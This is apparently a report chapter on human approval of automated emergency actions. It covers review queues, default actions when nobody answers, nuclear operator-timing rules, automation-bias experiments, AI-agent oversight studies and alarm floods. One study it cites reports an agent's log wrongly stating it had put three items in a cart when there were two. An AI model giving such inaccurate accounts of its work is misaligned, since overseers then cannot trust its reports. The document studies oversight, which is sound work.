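In such cases, the average length of a review is a poor measure of the risk. Suppose that most reviews take two minutes, but one in 100 overruns a nine-minute limit and leads to a blackout that costs 50,000,000. The overruns cost an average of 500,000 per proposal, about 24 times the 20,500 that the reviewer saves. Even if shorter delays cost nothing, review would save money only if fewer than one in about 2,400 reviews overran.

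Few control rooms will have timed enough emergency reviews to show that overruns are this rare. A designer can avoid the problem by making the system act on its own shortly before the limit. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, recommends testing whether foreseeable delays could cause "cliff edge effects" of this kind. The test is useful in any control room, because a designer who knows only the average response time could easily miss one.

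### When many requests arrive together

The delay in the inequality includes any time a request spends waiting for a free reviewer. Suppose 40 people review requests from a fleet of automated systems, and each handles one request a minute. On an ordinary day, 20 requests arrive every minute, and almost none has to wait.

Then a storm raises the rate to 60 requests a minute. The reviewers can clear only 40, so the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 600/40, or 15 minutes. This follows from Little's law, which says that the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) also uses this law in its design for a review system.

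A request that arrives 6.2 minutes into the surge waits 3.1 minutes and then takes a minute to review, which brings it to the earlier break-even point of 4.1 minutes. For later requests, skipping review would, on average, give better results. If the rate returns to 20 requests a minute after half an hour, the reviewers need another half hour to clear the backlog.

A large team may get little warning that it is close to its limit. With random arrivals averaging 38 a minute and some variation in review times, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of only about 20 seconds. Above 40 a minute, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

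These formulas usually assume that requests arrive independently. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, makes this assumption when it calculates waiting times for human approval. If independent requests averaged 20 a minute, a minute with 60 would practically never happen. But in an emergency, one storm can damage dozens of power lines, and many copies of the same software can reach the threshold for asking a person at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco, for example, robotaxis sent remote staff a surge of confirmation requests. Staffing levels based on an average day will therefore be too low in an emergency, when the reviews matter most.

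A staff of 60 reviewers would stop this queue from growing, but on ordinary days there would be work for only 20 of them. The existing 40 could also keep up by spending 40 seconds on each request instead of 60. With the earlier figures, the shorter review is worthwhile as long as reviewers still catch more than about 26% of the wrong proposals.

Reviewers may choose poorly which checks to shorten. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who weigh the value of their time against the expected loss from a missed error, and check a proposal only if it seems risky enough. As the queue grows, their time becomes more valuable, so they have reason to let more proposals through unchecked. This is sensible if they can tell which proposals are risky, but they might not check an error that is presented confidently.

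Long runs of requests also tire reviewers. In an example from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a reviewer who gets 500 requests a day starts approving them by reflex. In the storm example, if fatigue halves the share of errors that reviewers catch, the break-even delay drops to 1.1 minutes while the wait rises towards 15 minutes.

The system can instead send fewer requests. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes software that refers uncertain cases to people, and whose permitted error rate rises somewhat when they have no capacity left. The queue stays stable only if referrals arrive more slowly than the reviewers can handle them. At 60 decisions a minute, the 40 reviewers could take fewer than two-thirds of the decisions, and well below that if waits are to stay short.

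*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes limiting each reviewer's workload and reserving human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact. As with Singapore's list, a person would still have to review an urgent power cut, even though the review might come too late.

Reviewing actions afterwards also requires enough reviewers. *SARC* points out that a review is too slow if the wait outlasts the period in which someone can still undo the action without much loss. If software wrongly disconnects a clinic that has ten minutes of backup power, a reviewer who reaches the case after 15 minutes can restore the supply, but the clinic will already have lost power.

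### What to do when nobody answers

Some requests will get no answer in time, so designers have to choose whether the system then acts or holds by default. With the earlier figures, acting without an answer is wrong 5% of the time, at an average cost of 0.05 × 1,000,000, or 50,000. Holding blocks a correct proposal 95% of the time, at an average cost of 0.95 × 500,000, or 475,000. Acting has the lower average cost unless more than a third of the proposals are wrong.

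A safe state can be better than either. Suppose that cutting off only the factories that have agreed to it costs 100,000 on average, including any harm from the remaining shortage. The best default then depends on how much harm a wrong act does:

| Default on no answer | Wrong act costs 1,000,000 | Wrong act costs 5,000,000 | Wrong act costs 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 50,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
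| Hold | 475,000 | 475,000 | 475,000 |
| Move to a safe state | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Holding is never the least harmful option in this table, and it beats acting only when a wrong act does 20 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. It would do better if waiting did little harm, for instance when the proposal is to reconnect a line that may be damaged and customers can manage without it for another hour.

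The choice of default can matter more than how good the reviewer is. Under prior approval, the system holds when a request is missed, which in this example costs an average of 425,000 more than acting without review. An answered request saves at most 20,500. If reviewers miss more than about one request in 22, prior approval is worse than no review at all, even if every other answer is instant. Under a timed veto, a missed request only delays the action by the length of the countdown.

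This calculation assumes that the software's proposals are equally likely to be wrong whether or not a reviewer answers, but a flood that cuts the reviewer's phone line may also give the software false readings. A designer who expects this could make the system move to a safe state when the link to the reviewer fails, and let it act without approval when the link works but the reviewer is busy.

When reviewers receive more requests than they can handle, one of *SARC*'s options is to refuse them by default, which it describes as "fail-safe". This suits an agent's request to make a payment or delete files, since the user can usually allow the action later. But in a power shortage, refusing a proposed action leaves the grid in danger.

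The German reactor rule has a more useful test for whether an action is a safe default. It treats a protective action as clearly safe if triggering it by mistake cannot prevent any other protective action. An emergency reactor shutdown passes. Designers should avoid actions that fail, and must justify any they keep. Cutting off a district's power could easily fail a similar test, as happened in Texas when the cuts reached natural gas sites. A designer could deal with this by taking such sites off the list of places the system may disconnect.

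Under British nuclear guidance, operators should be able to start a safety system before the automatic signal does, and to step in if it fails. But they should not be able to stop a system that is working correctly while the signal still calls for it. This lets people add protection that the automation has missed, without letting them remove protection by mistake. It suits a reactor shutdown better than load shedding, where cutting off too many customers also does serious harm.

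### How long nuclear designers allow for operators

Nuclear engineers have long decided how soon after an emergency begins a design may rely on a person to act. Their rules mostly concern operators who start a safety action themselves, not people who approve software's proposals.

KTA's rule requires automatic protection, and a plant must be able to go 30 minutes before operators have to start any protective action by hand. The rule allows justified exceptions for very rare events. ONR likewise expects automatic protection against faults that need a response within about 30 minutes.

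ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would vary by event and plant. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed, face many alarms, and do not yet understand the situation. The rule gives them time to work out what is happening and requires designers to provide enough automatic protection to cover that time.

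In ONR's version, the 30 minutes start when the control room shows that a safety action is needed. The time needed to carry out the action is added to this. If the indication appears one minute after the need arises and the action takes five minutes, the plant must be able to tolerate a delay of at least 36 minutes. If operators need more than 30 minutes to diagnose the problem, designers must use the longer time. New information does not restart the 30 minutes.

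The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 set shorter times for some events. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give its minimum times, in which n is the number of separate manipulations, such as operating a switch:

| Expected frequency at one reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
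| between once in 10 and once in 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

Operators get more time for rarer events, presumably because they are less likely to recognise such events. The times are minimums for deciding whether a design may rely on an operator to act, and ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) warns against using them as response times in procedures or training. They apply only to events in which the reactor has already shut down automatically, so the most urgent step does not depend on an operator.

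The standard also limits the harm from a human mistake. According to the US nuclear regulator's notice *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (NRC, 1997), a design may rely on an operator only if one wrong action would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. Few emergency approvals on a power grid would meet this condition, because one wrong decision could black out a district.

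Lee and colleagues, who work for the Korean engineering company KEPCO E&C, argue that assuming operators take a flat 30 minutes to respond is too cautious for common events. Their example is a break in a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling circuit. Several Korean plants use the 30-minute figure for this event, but the American design on which they are based uses 10. The longer assumption makes the calculated consequences worse, although real operators would not wait that long.

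The evidence behind the shorter times is hard to judge. Lee and colleagues trace them to simulator measurements from 1984, with enough time allowed to cover 95% of responses. But according to an NRC document on the early drafting, the drafters recognised that they lacked adequate data. In 1995, the NRC's advisers opposed using the standard to decide which actions needed automation, because they could not review its technical basis. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) records that their concern remained unresolved. The current edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers methods for calculating and validating the time manual actions need.

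A 1982 analysis in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* assumes that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands. It assumes that trained operators fail once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. The analysts thought their overall estimate of costs and benefits could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. The commission eventually judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern, and closed the issue without requiring more automation.

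Practice on a simulator helps only if it covers the failure that operators face. In 1996, the owner of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey changed the emergency cooling procedure and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to switch to a different water supply after a small leak. NRC inspectors found too little evidence that this was enough time in the worst case, when a particular valve failed to close. The simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews had never shown they could handle it in time.

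A person who approves a proposal from software has less to do than these operators, because the software has already diagnosed the problem and chosen an action. But to catch a wrong diagnosis, the reviewer has to redo at least part of it from the evidence, and for an unfamiliar event that could take much of the 20 minutes in the American standard.

Approval can be faster when there is little to diagnose. ONR accepts that a crane driver may respond to an alarm in well under 30 minutes, because the driver is already paying attention, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right response is always to stop. A reviewer who only has to check whether anyone is working on a line before software re-energises it may also be able to respond quickly, if the screen reliably shows where the crews are.

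## Experiments on people who check automated advice

Experiments can measure how many wrong proposals reviewers catch and how many correct ones they reject. Most have used pilots, students or soldiers in simulators, but one used real emergency calls.

### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

A person whose heart has stopped is more likely to survive if someone nearby starts CPR at once, but often the caller starts only when the dispatcher recognises the cardiac arrest and explains what to do. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the software could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore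 it, or accept it and immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board. This was a form of prior approval, since the alert did nothing by itself.

The trial ran for 16 months from September 2018, with nurses and paramedics as the dispatchers. Whenever the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers later checked the calls against Denmark's cardiac arrest register. They excluded false alerts, calls in which CPR had already begun and a few other groups, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

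| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time until the software suspected it | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Across all 169,049 calls that the software processed, however, it flagged 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%.

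Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result mainly to dispatchers not complying with the alerts. They think dispatchers needed more confidence in the software and more training with it. The same dispatchers also handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and then done better on calls without them. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the tool did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers had no explanation to help them judge the alerts.

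Ignored alerts can explain only part of the result, though. Dispatchers missed only 22 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert. Without alerts they recognised 90.5% of arrests, so even perfect compliance would have added only 9.5 percentage points, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of about 10. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the true effect could be anywhere from 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial is good evidence against a large benefit but does not rule out a small one.

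Dispatchers recognised a much larger share of the arrests the software flagged than of arrests in general, even when they did not see the alert. The exclusions make the two figures hard to compare exactly, but people and software probably tended to miss the same calls. If so, each was a weaker check on the other than their separate accuracy figures suggest.

Dispatchers also had good reason to be cautious, because more than four in five alerts were false. The software wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the calls that were not cardiac arrests, but there were about 168,000 of those and only 1,110 arrests. That gives roughly 4,400 false alerts and 940 correct ones. Half of the alerts would have been correct if the false-alert rate had been about 0.6%. Newer speech models may well achieve that, but any detector of rare emergencies needs a very low false-alert rate for most of its alerts to be correct.

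Dispatchers took an average of 20 seconds to recognise the arrest after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds from the same point in the call when the software suppressed it. The alert therefore saved about two seconds. Acting on it directly would have saved about 20 seconds and caught 54 more arrests across the two groups. Doing so would also have sent 1,519 extra ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest.

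A service with ambulances to spare might accept sending some to false alerts, and a dispatcher could recall an ambulance after learning that the alert was false. But automatic dispatch would not get CPR started, because the dispatcher still has to believe the alert before telling the caller to begin. The trial did not test automatic dispatch or measure whether the alerts saved lives.

The dispatchers failed to recognise 6.9% of the arrests that the software correctly showed them. The break-even example assumes that reviewers refuse 2% of correct proposals. If they refused 6.9% instead, those refusals alone would cancel the benefit of the review.

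### Approval compared with a veto

Psychologists who study automation call prior approval "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception". Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well people give informed consent. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction's goals were incompatible, or the aircraft's automation was about to carry out the instruction inappropriately.

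The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly when the problem lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

A 1992 crash near Strasbourg shows how serious this kind of mistake can be. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, recounts that the crew of an Airbus A320 tried to enter a gentle angle of descent. The autopilot was in a different mode, so the same input made the aircraft descend at 3,300 feet a minute, and the crew did not realise they had told it to do so. A grid operator could make a similar mistake by approving a 20 MW cut in the right district without noticing that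 the switching plan also disconnects a neighbouring water works. An approval screen should therefore show everything the action will change and highlight anything the operator did not ask for.

Vetoes have problems too. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 students, officer trainees and serving military personnel each supervise four simulated military drones. Each participant used one of four versions of the software, which ranged from a table of deadlines to a system that armed and fired the weapons itself when preset conditions were met. The most automated version displayed a box up to 30 seconds before each action so that the operator could veto it.

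The veto version gave the best results on several measures, but its users showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. A less automated version recommended changes to the schedule and left people to request them. Its users put too much effort into perfecting the whole schedule. So neither version reliably directed people's attention to the decisions that most needed it.

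Cummings and Mitchell also summarise two earlier experiments by Ruff and colleagues in which one person supervised up to four drones. In one, people who had to approve each action performed better and understood the situation better than people who could veto actions or did everything by hand, but the other experiment found no difference.

One possible reason vetoes are weak is that a distracted reviewer approves the action by doing nothing. Timing an intervention is also difficult, because acting early means overruling the software before it is clear that anything is wrong, while waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to fix the problem. Dekker and Woods studied this dilemma with working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. With a fixed countdown, reviewers at least know how long they have, but the decisive evidence may still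 arrive after it ends.

Together, these experiments slightly favour prior approval when the reviewer has time to answer every request. They provide little evidence about requests that nobody answers, where a veto has its main advantage.

The display can matter as much as the choice between approval and veto. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) had five experienced military drone operators monitor the condition of five simulated aircraft. With a paper checklist and only one aircraft on the screen at a time, checking one aircraft took five minutes. When the screen showed all five and marked abnormal values, it took two, and operators noticed most faults in about five seconds. But finding the cause of a fault had taken an average of 13 minutes, and the new display did not help with that.

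The same five people did the tests in order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The 13 minutes matter more for approval, because a reviewer who needs to know why something is wrong may use up all the available time, even if a good display shows the problem almost immediately.

Porat and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cummings and colleagues in which an automated planner offered new plans for a group of unmanned vehicles at three different rates. Rapid replanning overloaded the operators and made the overall results worse. A load-shedding system that revises its proposal every few seconds could have the same effect, even if each revision is slightly better than the last.

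### When the advice is wrong

The Copenhagen dispatchers sometimes disregarded correct advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports the opposite error, in which people trusted advice too much. In the first of its two experiments, 135 students on simulated drone flights had to decide whether each of 12 destinations held enemies or civilians. They saw eight images in a row, for 650 milliseconds each, and gave an answer. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, students reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

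The dispatchers could listen to a caller and draw on their medical training, and they knew most alerts were false. The students had seen some images for only a few seconds and had no particular reason to think the robot was guessing. People may rely on a machine most when their own evidence is weakest, which is also when they are least able to notice its errors. A grid operator facing an unfamiliar pattern of voltages could be in a position more like the students' than the dispatchers'.

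*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. When the automation worked, more automation generally improved performance and reduced the person's workload. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation tended to do worse and were less aware of the situation. These problems were most likely when the automation moved from gathering and analysing information to choosing the action.

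Software that asks for approval has already chosen an action, so its users are exposed to this problem. It could instead show the shortage and the available options without choosing one. This may keep operators more alert, but they would need longer to decide, so it mainly suits slow emergencies.

A larger meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. It fell short mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

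These experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and few of the tasks were emergencies. Newer systems may outperform people on more of these decisions, which would make a person's approval less useful on average. But the operator could still be the better judge in a rare emergency, and an average over many cases might not show this.

### Checking AI agents

AI agents give a reviewer more to check, because a single answer can depend on dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of people who checked an agent that browses the web and works with files.

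In the first study, employees of a large technology company gave an agent, Magentic-UI, three tasks at once. It showed its plan, a description of each action and screenshots, and asked for approval before any irreversible action. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although there were only two.

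Next, the researchers tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary of what the task required and how the agent had met those requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's approach was reasonable. A proposal to cut off a district could mislead an operator in the same way if the software followed a sensible procedure but used the previous day's reservoir reading.

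For the last study, the researchers built a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to mean much with 12 people. When they missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

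Finding errors faster is useful in an emergency because it shortens the delay without reducing the number of errors caught. The extra confidence is a drawback if it makes reviewers less willing to listen to someone who phones the control room with contrary information. The participants checked recipes and ticket prices, so the studies are better evidence about how to lay out an approval screen than about how many errors a trained operator would miss.

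### Letting an AI decide who is treated first

In triage, the AI and the reviewer may disagree because they have different priorities, even when neither has made an error. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, physicians who made rapid triage decisions with advice from software also differed among themselves. Some relied on official checklists, while others gave more weight to clinical experience or available resources. Their median trust in the software was 4 out of 10.

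The US military research agency DARPA has tried to deal with such differences by matching the AI to the person. In its 3.5-year programme In the Moment, researchers test whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. DARPA (2022) announced that the first phase would focus on triage in small military units. The researchers first measure how someone makes hard choices, such as whether to treat members of their own unit first or to put innocent victims ahead of the person who caused the incident. They then set an AI to decide in a similar way.

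In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. When participants had to delegate to either a matched AI or a standard one, they chose the matched AI 85% of the time. Participants also trusted an AI more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so resemblance accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

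The 85% does not measure how many participants would have preferred to approve each decision themselves, because they had to pick one of two AIs. Nor does it show that the matched AI made better decisions. A medic might delegate to a system that favours the medic's own unit, even when the army would rather treat the most badly injured first. An AI matched to the shift operator would have a similar defect in managing a city's power cuts, because officials with a public mandate should set the priorities.

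In October 2025, researchers from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tried the same methods with medics at two sites in England. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants read the decisions of a supposed lead medic and said whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Withholding this separates the effect of shared priorities from attitudes to AI, but it also means the trial cannot show whether participants would knowingly delegate to an AI. Dstl's account, from March 2026, gives no results.

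The programme's second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber security, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors. This phase aims to delegate decisions to AI with no person in the loop. Such delegation comes close to advance authorisation if people can examine a system's priorities beforehand and accept them. The experiments could help to show which descriptions of an AI's behaviour people understand, but so far they have mainly measured which AI people prefer.

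### Simulated power grids

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has spent several years designing an AI assistant for its operators. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues explain that operators mostly look for solutions by hand, test them in a simulator and choose between them from experience. The proposed assistant would recommend actions and leave the final decision to the operator. The designers want operators to keep solving some problems manually to guard against the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

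The operator also has to answer early enough for the action to work. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, call the latest possible moment the "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and a power station needs 10 minutes to change its output, the operator has five minutes to approve the change. Opening a switch takes far less time, so the operator could wait almost until the deadline to approve that option.

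RTE and its partners also organise competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which AI agents operate a simulated grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which agents also had to warn the operator before losing control of the grid. The ideal warning came 35 minutes before the grid failed, to give the operator time to study the problem. Warnings sent less than 10 minutes or more than an hour ahead did not count.

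In place of a human operator, the organisers gave each agent an "attention budget" that limited how often it could raise an alarm. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent that raised too many alarms would be unable to raise one when it needed to.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 simulated weeks. In the eight weeks that each failed, the winner gave a valid warning five times and the runner-up four. The winner's other three warnings came only ten minutes before the collapse. Late warnings often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line, which the agents could not foresee. The runner-up raised more alarms. For 10% of the time, it had too little budget left to raise another, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

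The organisers then tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when a line was out of service and others were overloaded. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when the agent took no action, but in only 10 when the agent solved problems, partly because the rule wasted alarms on overloads that the agent then fixed. An improved rule, which simulated the loss of vulnerable lines, raised these counts to 21 and 13.

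This is a problem for any design in which a capable system handles the routine work and alerts a person when something goes wrong. The system deals with the predictable problems itself, so the remaining failures are harder to predict, and the person may hear about them too late. Agents have improved much since 2021 and might now give better warnings. However, no agent can give 35 minutes' notice of a lightning strike, so it would still matter what the system does by default when nobody answers.

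Controlled tests in which working grid operators approve or veto an AI's emergency proposals seem to be rare. However, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool that a high-voltage grid operator has put into its control room. Most such tools make a single recommendation for the operator to accept or reject. GridOptions instead gives evidence for and against a range of options, which is meant to keep operators from trusting the software too much or too little.

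The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues suggests that this design is promising, but installing a tool does not test it. A proper test would give the same operators a set of cases with and without the tool, include some cases in which all of its options were bad, and record how long the operators took. Cassiadoro and colleagues, who draw on decades of control-room experience, write that staff are traditionally hesitant to accept new automation and want to be able to take manual control if it malfunctions. Operators might therefore check such a tool more carefully at first than students check a robot, and become less careful if it is right for months.

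### From the laboratory to the control room

A detection rate from one of these studies is an unreliable basis for designing an approval step, because most of the studies differ from a control room in ways that would change the rate. Some differences would raise it and others would lower it.

Operators may catch more errors than students, who usually know much less about the task, but expertise does not help much when the display fails to show what the automation is about to do. The pilots who missed conflicts in Olson and Sarter's experiment were qualified on the aircraft.

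The sessions were also short. Participants in the drone experiment had up to two hours of training and then did two half-hour tests, so the results cannot show how trust in a system changes over a year or how fatigue affects people over a whole shift. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives recommendations for experiments in which people use the same algorithm repeatedly. Such experiments would be especially useful for emergency systems, because an operator may approve hundreds of sound routine proposals before seeing one that matters.

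A mistake in a simulator does not cut off anyone's power or kill anyone. People might check automated advice more carefully when the consequences are real. They might also refuse a necessary power cut because they do not want to be responsible for it, and simulator studies would probably underestimate how often that happens.

The largest distortion in these experiments may come from how often the automation is wrong. Every descent in Olson and Sarter's experiment contained a conflict, whereas a good load-shedding system might make one bad proposal in 20, or one in 1,000. People tend to overlook problems they rarely encounter, so they would probably catch a smaller share of a reliable system's mistakes than they catch in the laboratory.

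Small samples add to the uncertainty. Suppose a control room tests its reviewers with 20 wrong proposals and they catch 12. The observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would put the break-even delay in the earlier example between 2 and 5.9 minutes. If 5% of proposals are wrong, reviewers would have to handle about 400 ordinary proposals before they saw 20 errors. Planting errors is quicker, but the control room has to keep them rare, or reviewers will start looking for them and do better in the test than they would in an emergency.

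## Overload and fatigue: records from control rooms, dispatch centres and robotaxis

During an emergency in a working control room, nobody can limit how many decisions people face the way a researcher can in an experiment. The longest records of what happens then come from refineries and chemical plants, where engineers have counted alarms for decades.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

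Unlike an approval request, an alarm only signals a problem, and the operator still has to work out the cause and choose a response. But both take up the same person's time, so limits on how many alarms an operator can handle are a rough guide to the limits for approval requests.

The best-known alarm limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body. The fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reproduces the first edition's ratings and adds ratings for 2 to 5 and 10 to 20 alarms, which the guide had left out.

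| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | under 1 | very likely acceptable |
| | 1 to 2 | manageable |
| | 2 to 5 | possibly too demanding |
| | 5 to 10 | likely too demanding |
| | over 10 | very likely unacceptable |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | under 10 | should be manageable, unless several need a complex response |
| | 10 to 20 | possibly hard to cope with |
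| | 20 to 100 | hard to cope with |
| | over 100 | excessive; the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system |

These limits began as informed judgement. According to *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015), the guide rests largely on a 1990s survey for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The survey found an average of about five alarms every ten minutes. The trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* reports that the targets in EEMUA 191, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 draw largely on the experience of companies that sat on the committees.

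The limits for normal operation and for upsets also have different purposes. In normal operation, one alarm every ten minutes, or about 150 a day, leaves operators enough time for their other duties, according to Chemical Engineering. Two every ten minutes, or about 300 a day, is the "maximum manageable". The limit after an upset is closer to what a person can do when working at full capacity.

Later research supports the upset limit better than the everyday one. Reising and Montgomery describe a 2004 analysis of simulator training videos, which estimated that operators need about 49 seconds to respond to an alarm. Other research suggests that people should be busy no more than 80% of the time, which raises the figure to about a minute per alarm. The earlier queue example assumed the same pace for approval requests.

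Researchers at Louisiana State University then tested different alarm rates on a pipeline simulator. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, students responded equally fast to one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but more slowly to 20. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, calls the drop in performance between ten and 20 alarms severe. Students also responded faster when the screen grouped alarms by category instead of listing them in order of arrival. A 2015 journal article with the same title as Uhack's work recommends both the grouped display and a limit of one alarm a minute.

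Few plants kept to that limit when something went wrong. Reising and Montgomery collected logs from 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, and more than half were at the "manageable" level or better. But 24 of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. Only two never had more than 20 in ten minutes, and they may not have had a serious upset. The companies mostly supplied data from their better consoles, so alarm rates across the industry were probably higher. The logs are more than 20 years old, and some plants will have since installed software that suppresses redundant alarms.

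An average rate therefore gives little idea of what an operator faces in an emergency. An operator who has time for a new approval step that takes up five minutes of an ordinary hour may have no time for it when the plant is in trouble.

### Milford Haven and other alarm floods

In engineering, an alarm flood is a burst of alarms that exceeds what an operator can manage. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and treats the flood as over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

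The standard case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. It followed about five hours of alarms, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not leave. In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms. At one minute per alarm, the pair would have needed more than two hours to deal with them.

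HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists excessive alarms among several causes. The screens gave no overview of the process, the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but would not have corrected the false valve reading. If software had proposed a shutdown in those 11 minutes, the operators might well have missed the request among hundreds of other messages.

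Overload can also build up slowly. Two people died in explosions at an Australian gas plant in 1998, and Melbourne lost its gas supply for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that the plant's operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, only slightly above the "maximum manageable" level, and routinely ignored them. During one incident, they received 8,500, at about 12 a minute. Ignoring most alarms may have been reasonable if few required action, but the habit leaves operators badly prepared for an alarm that does require it.

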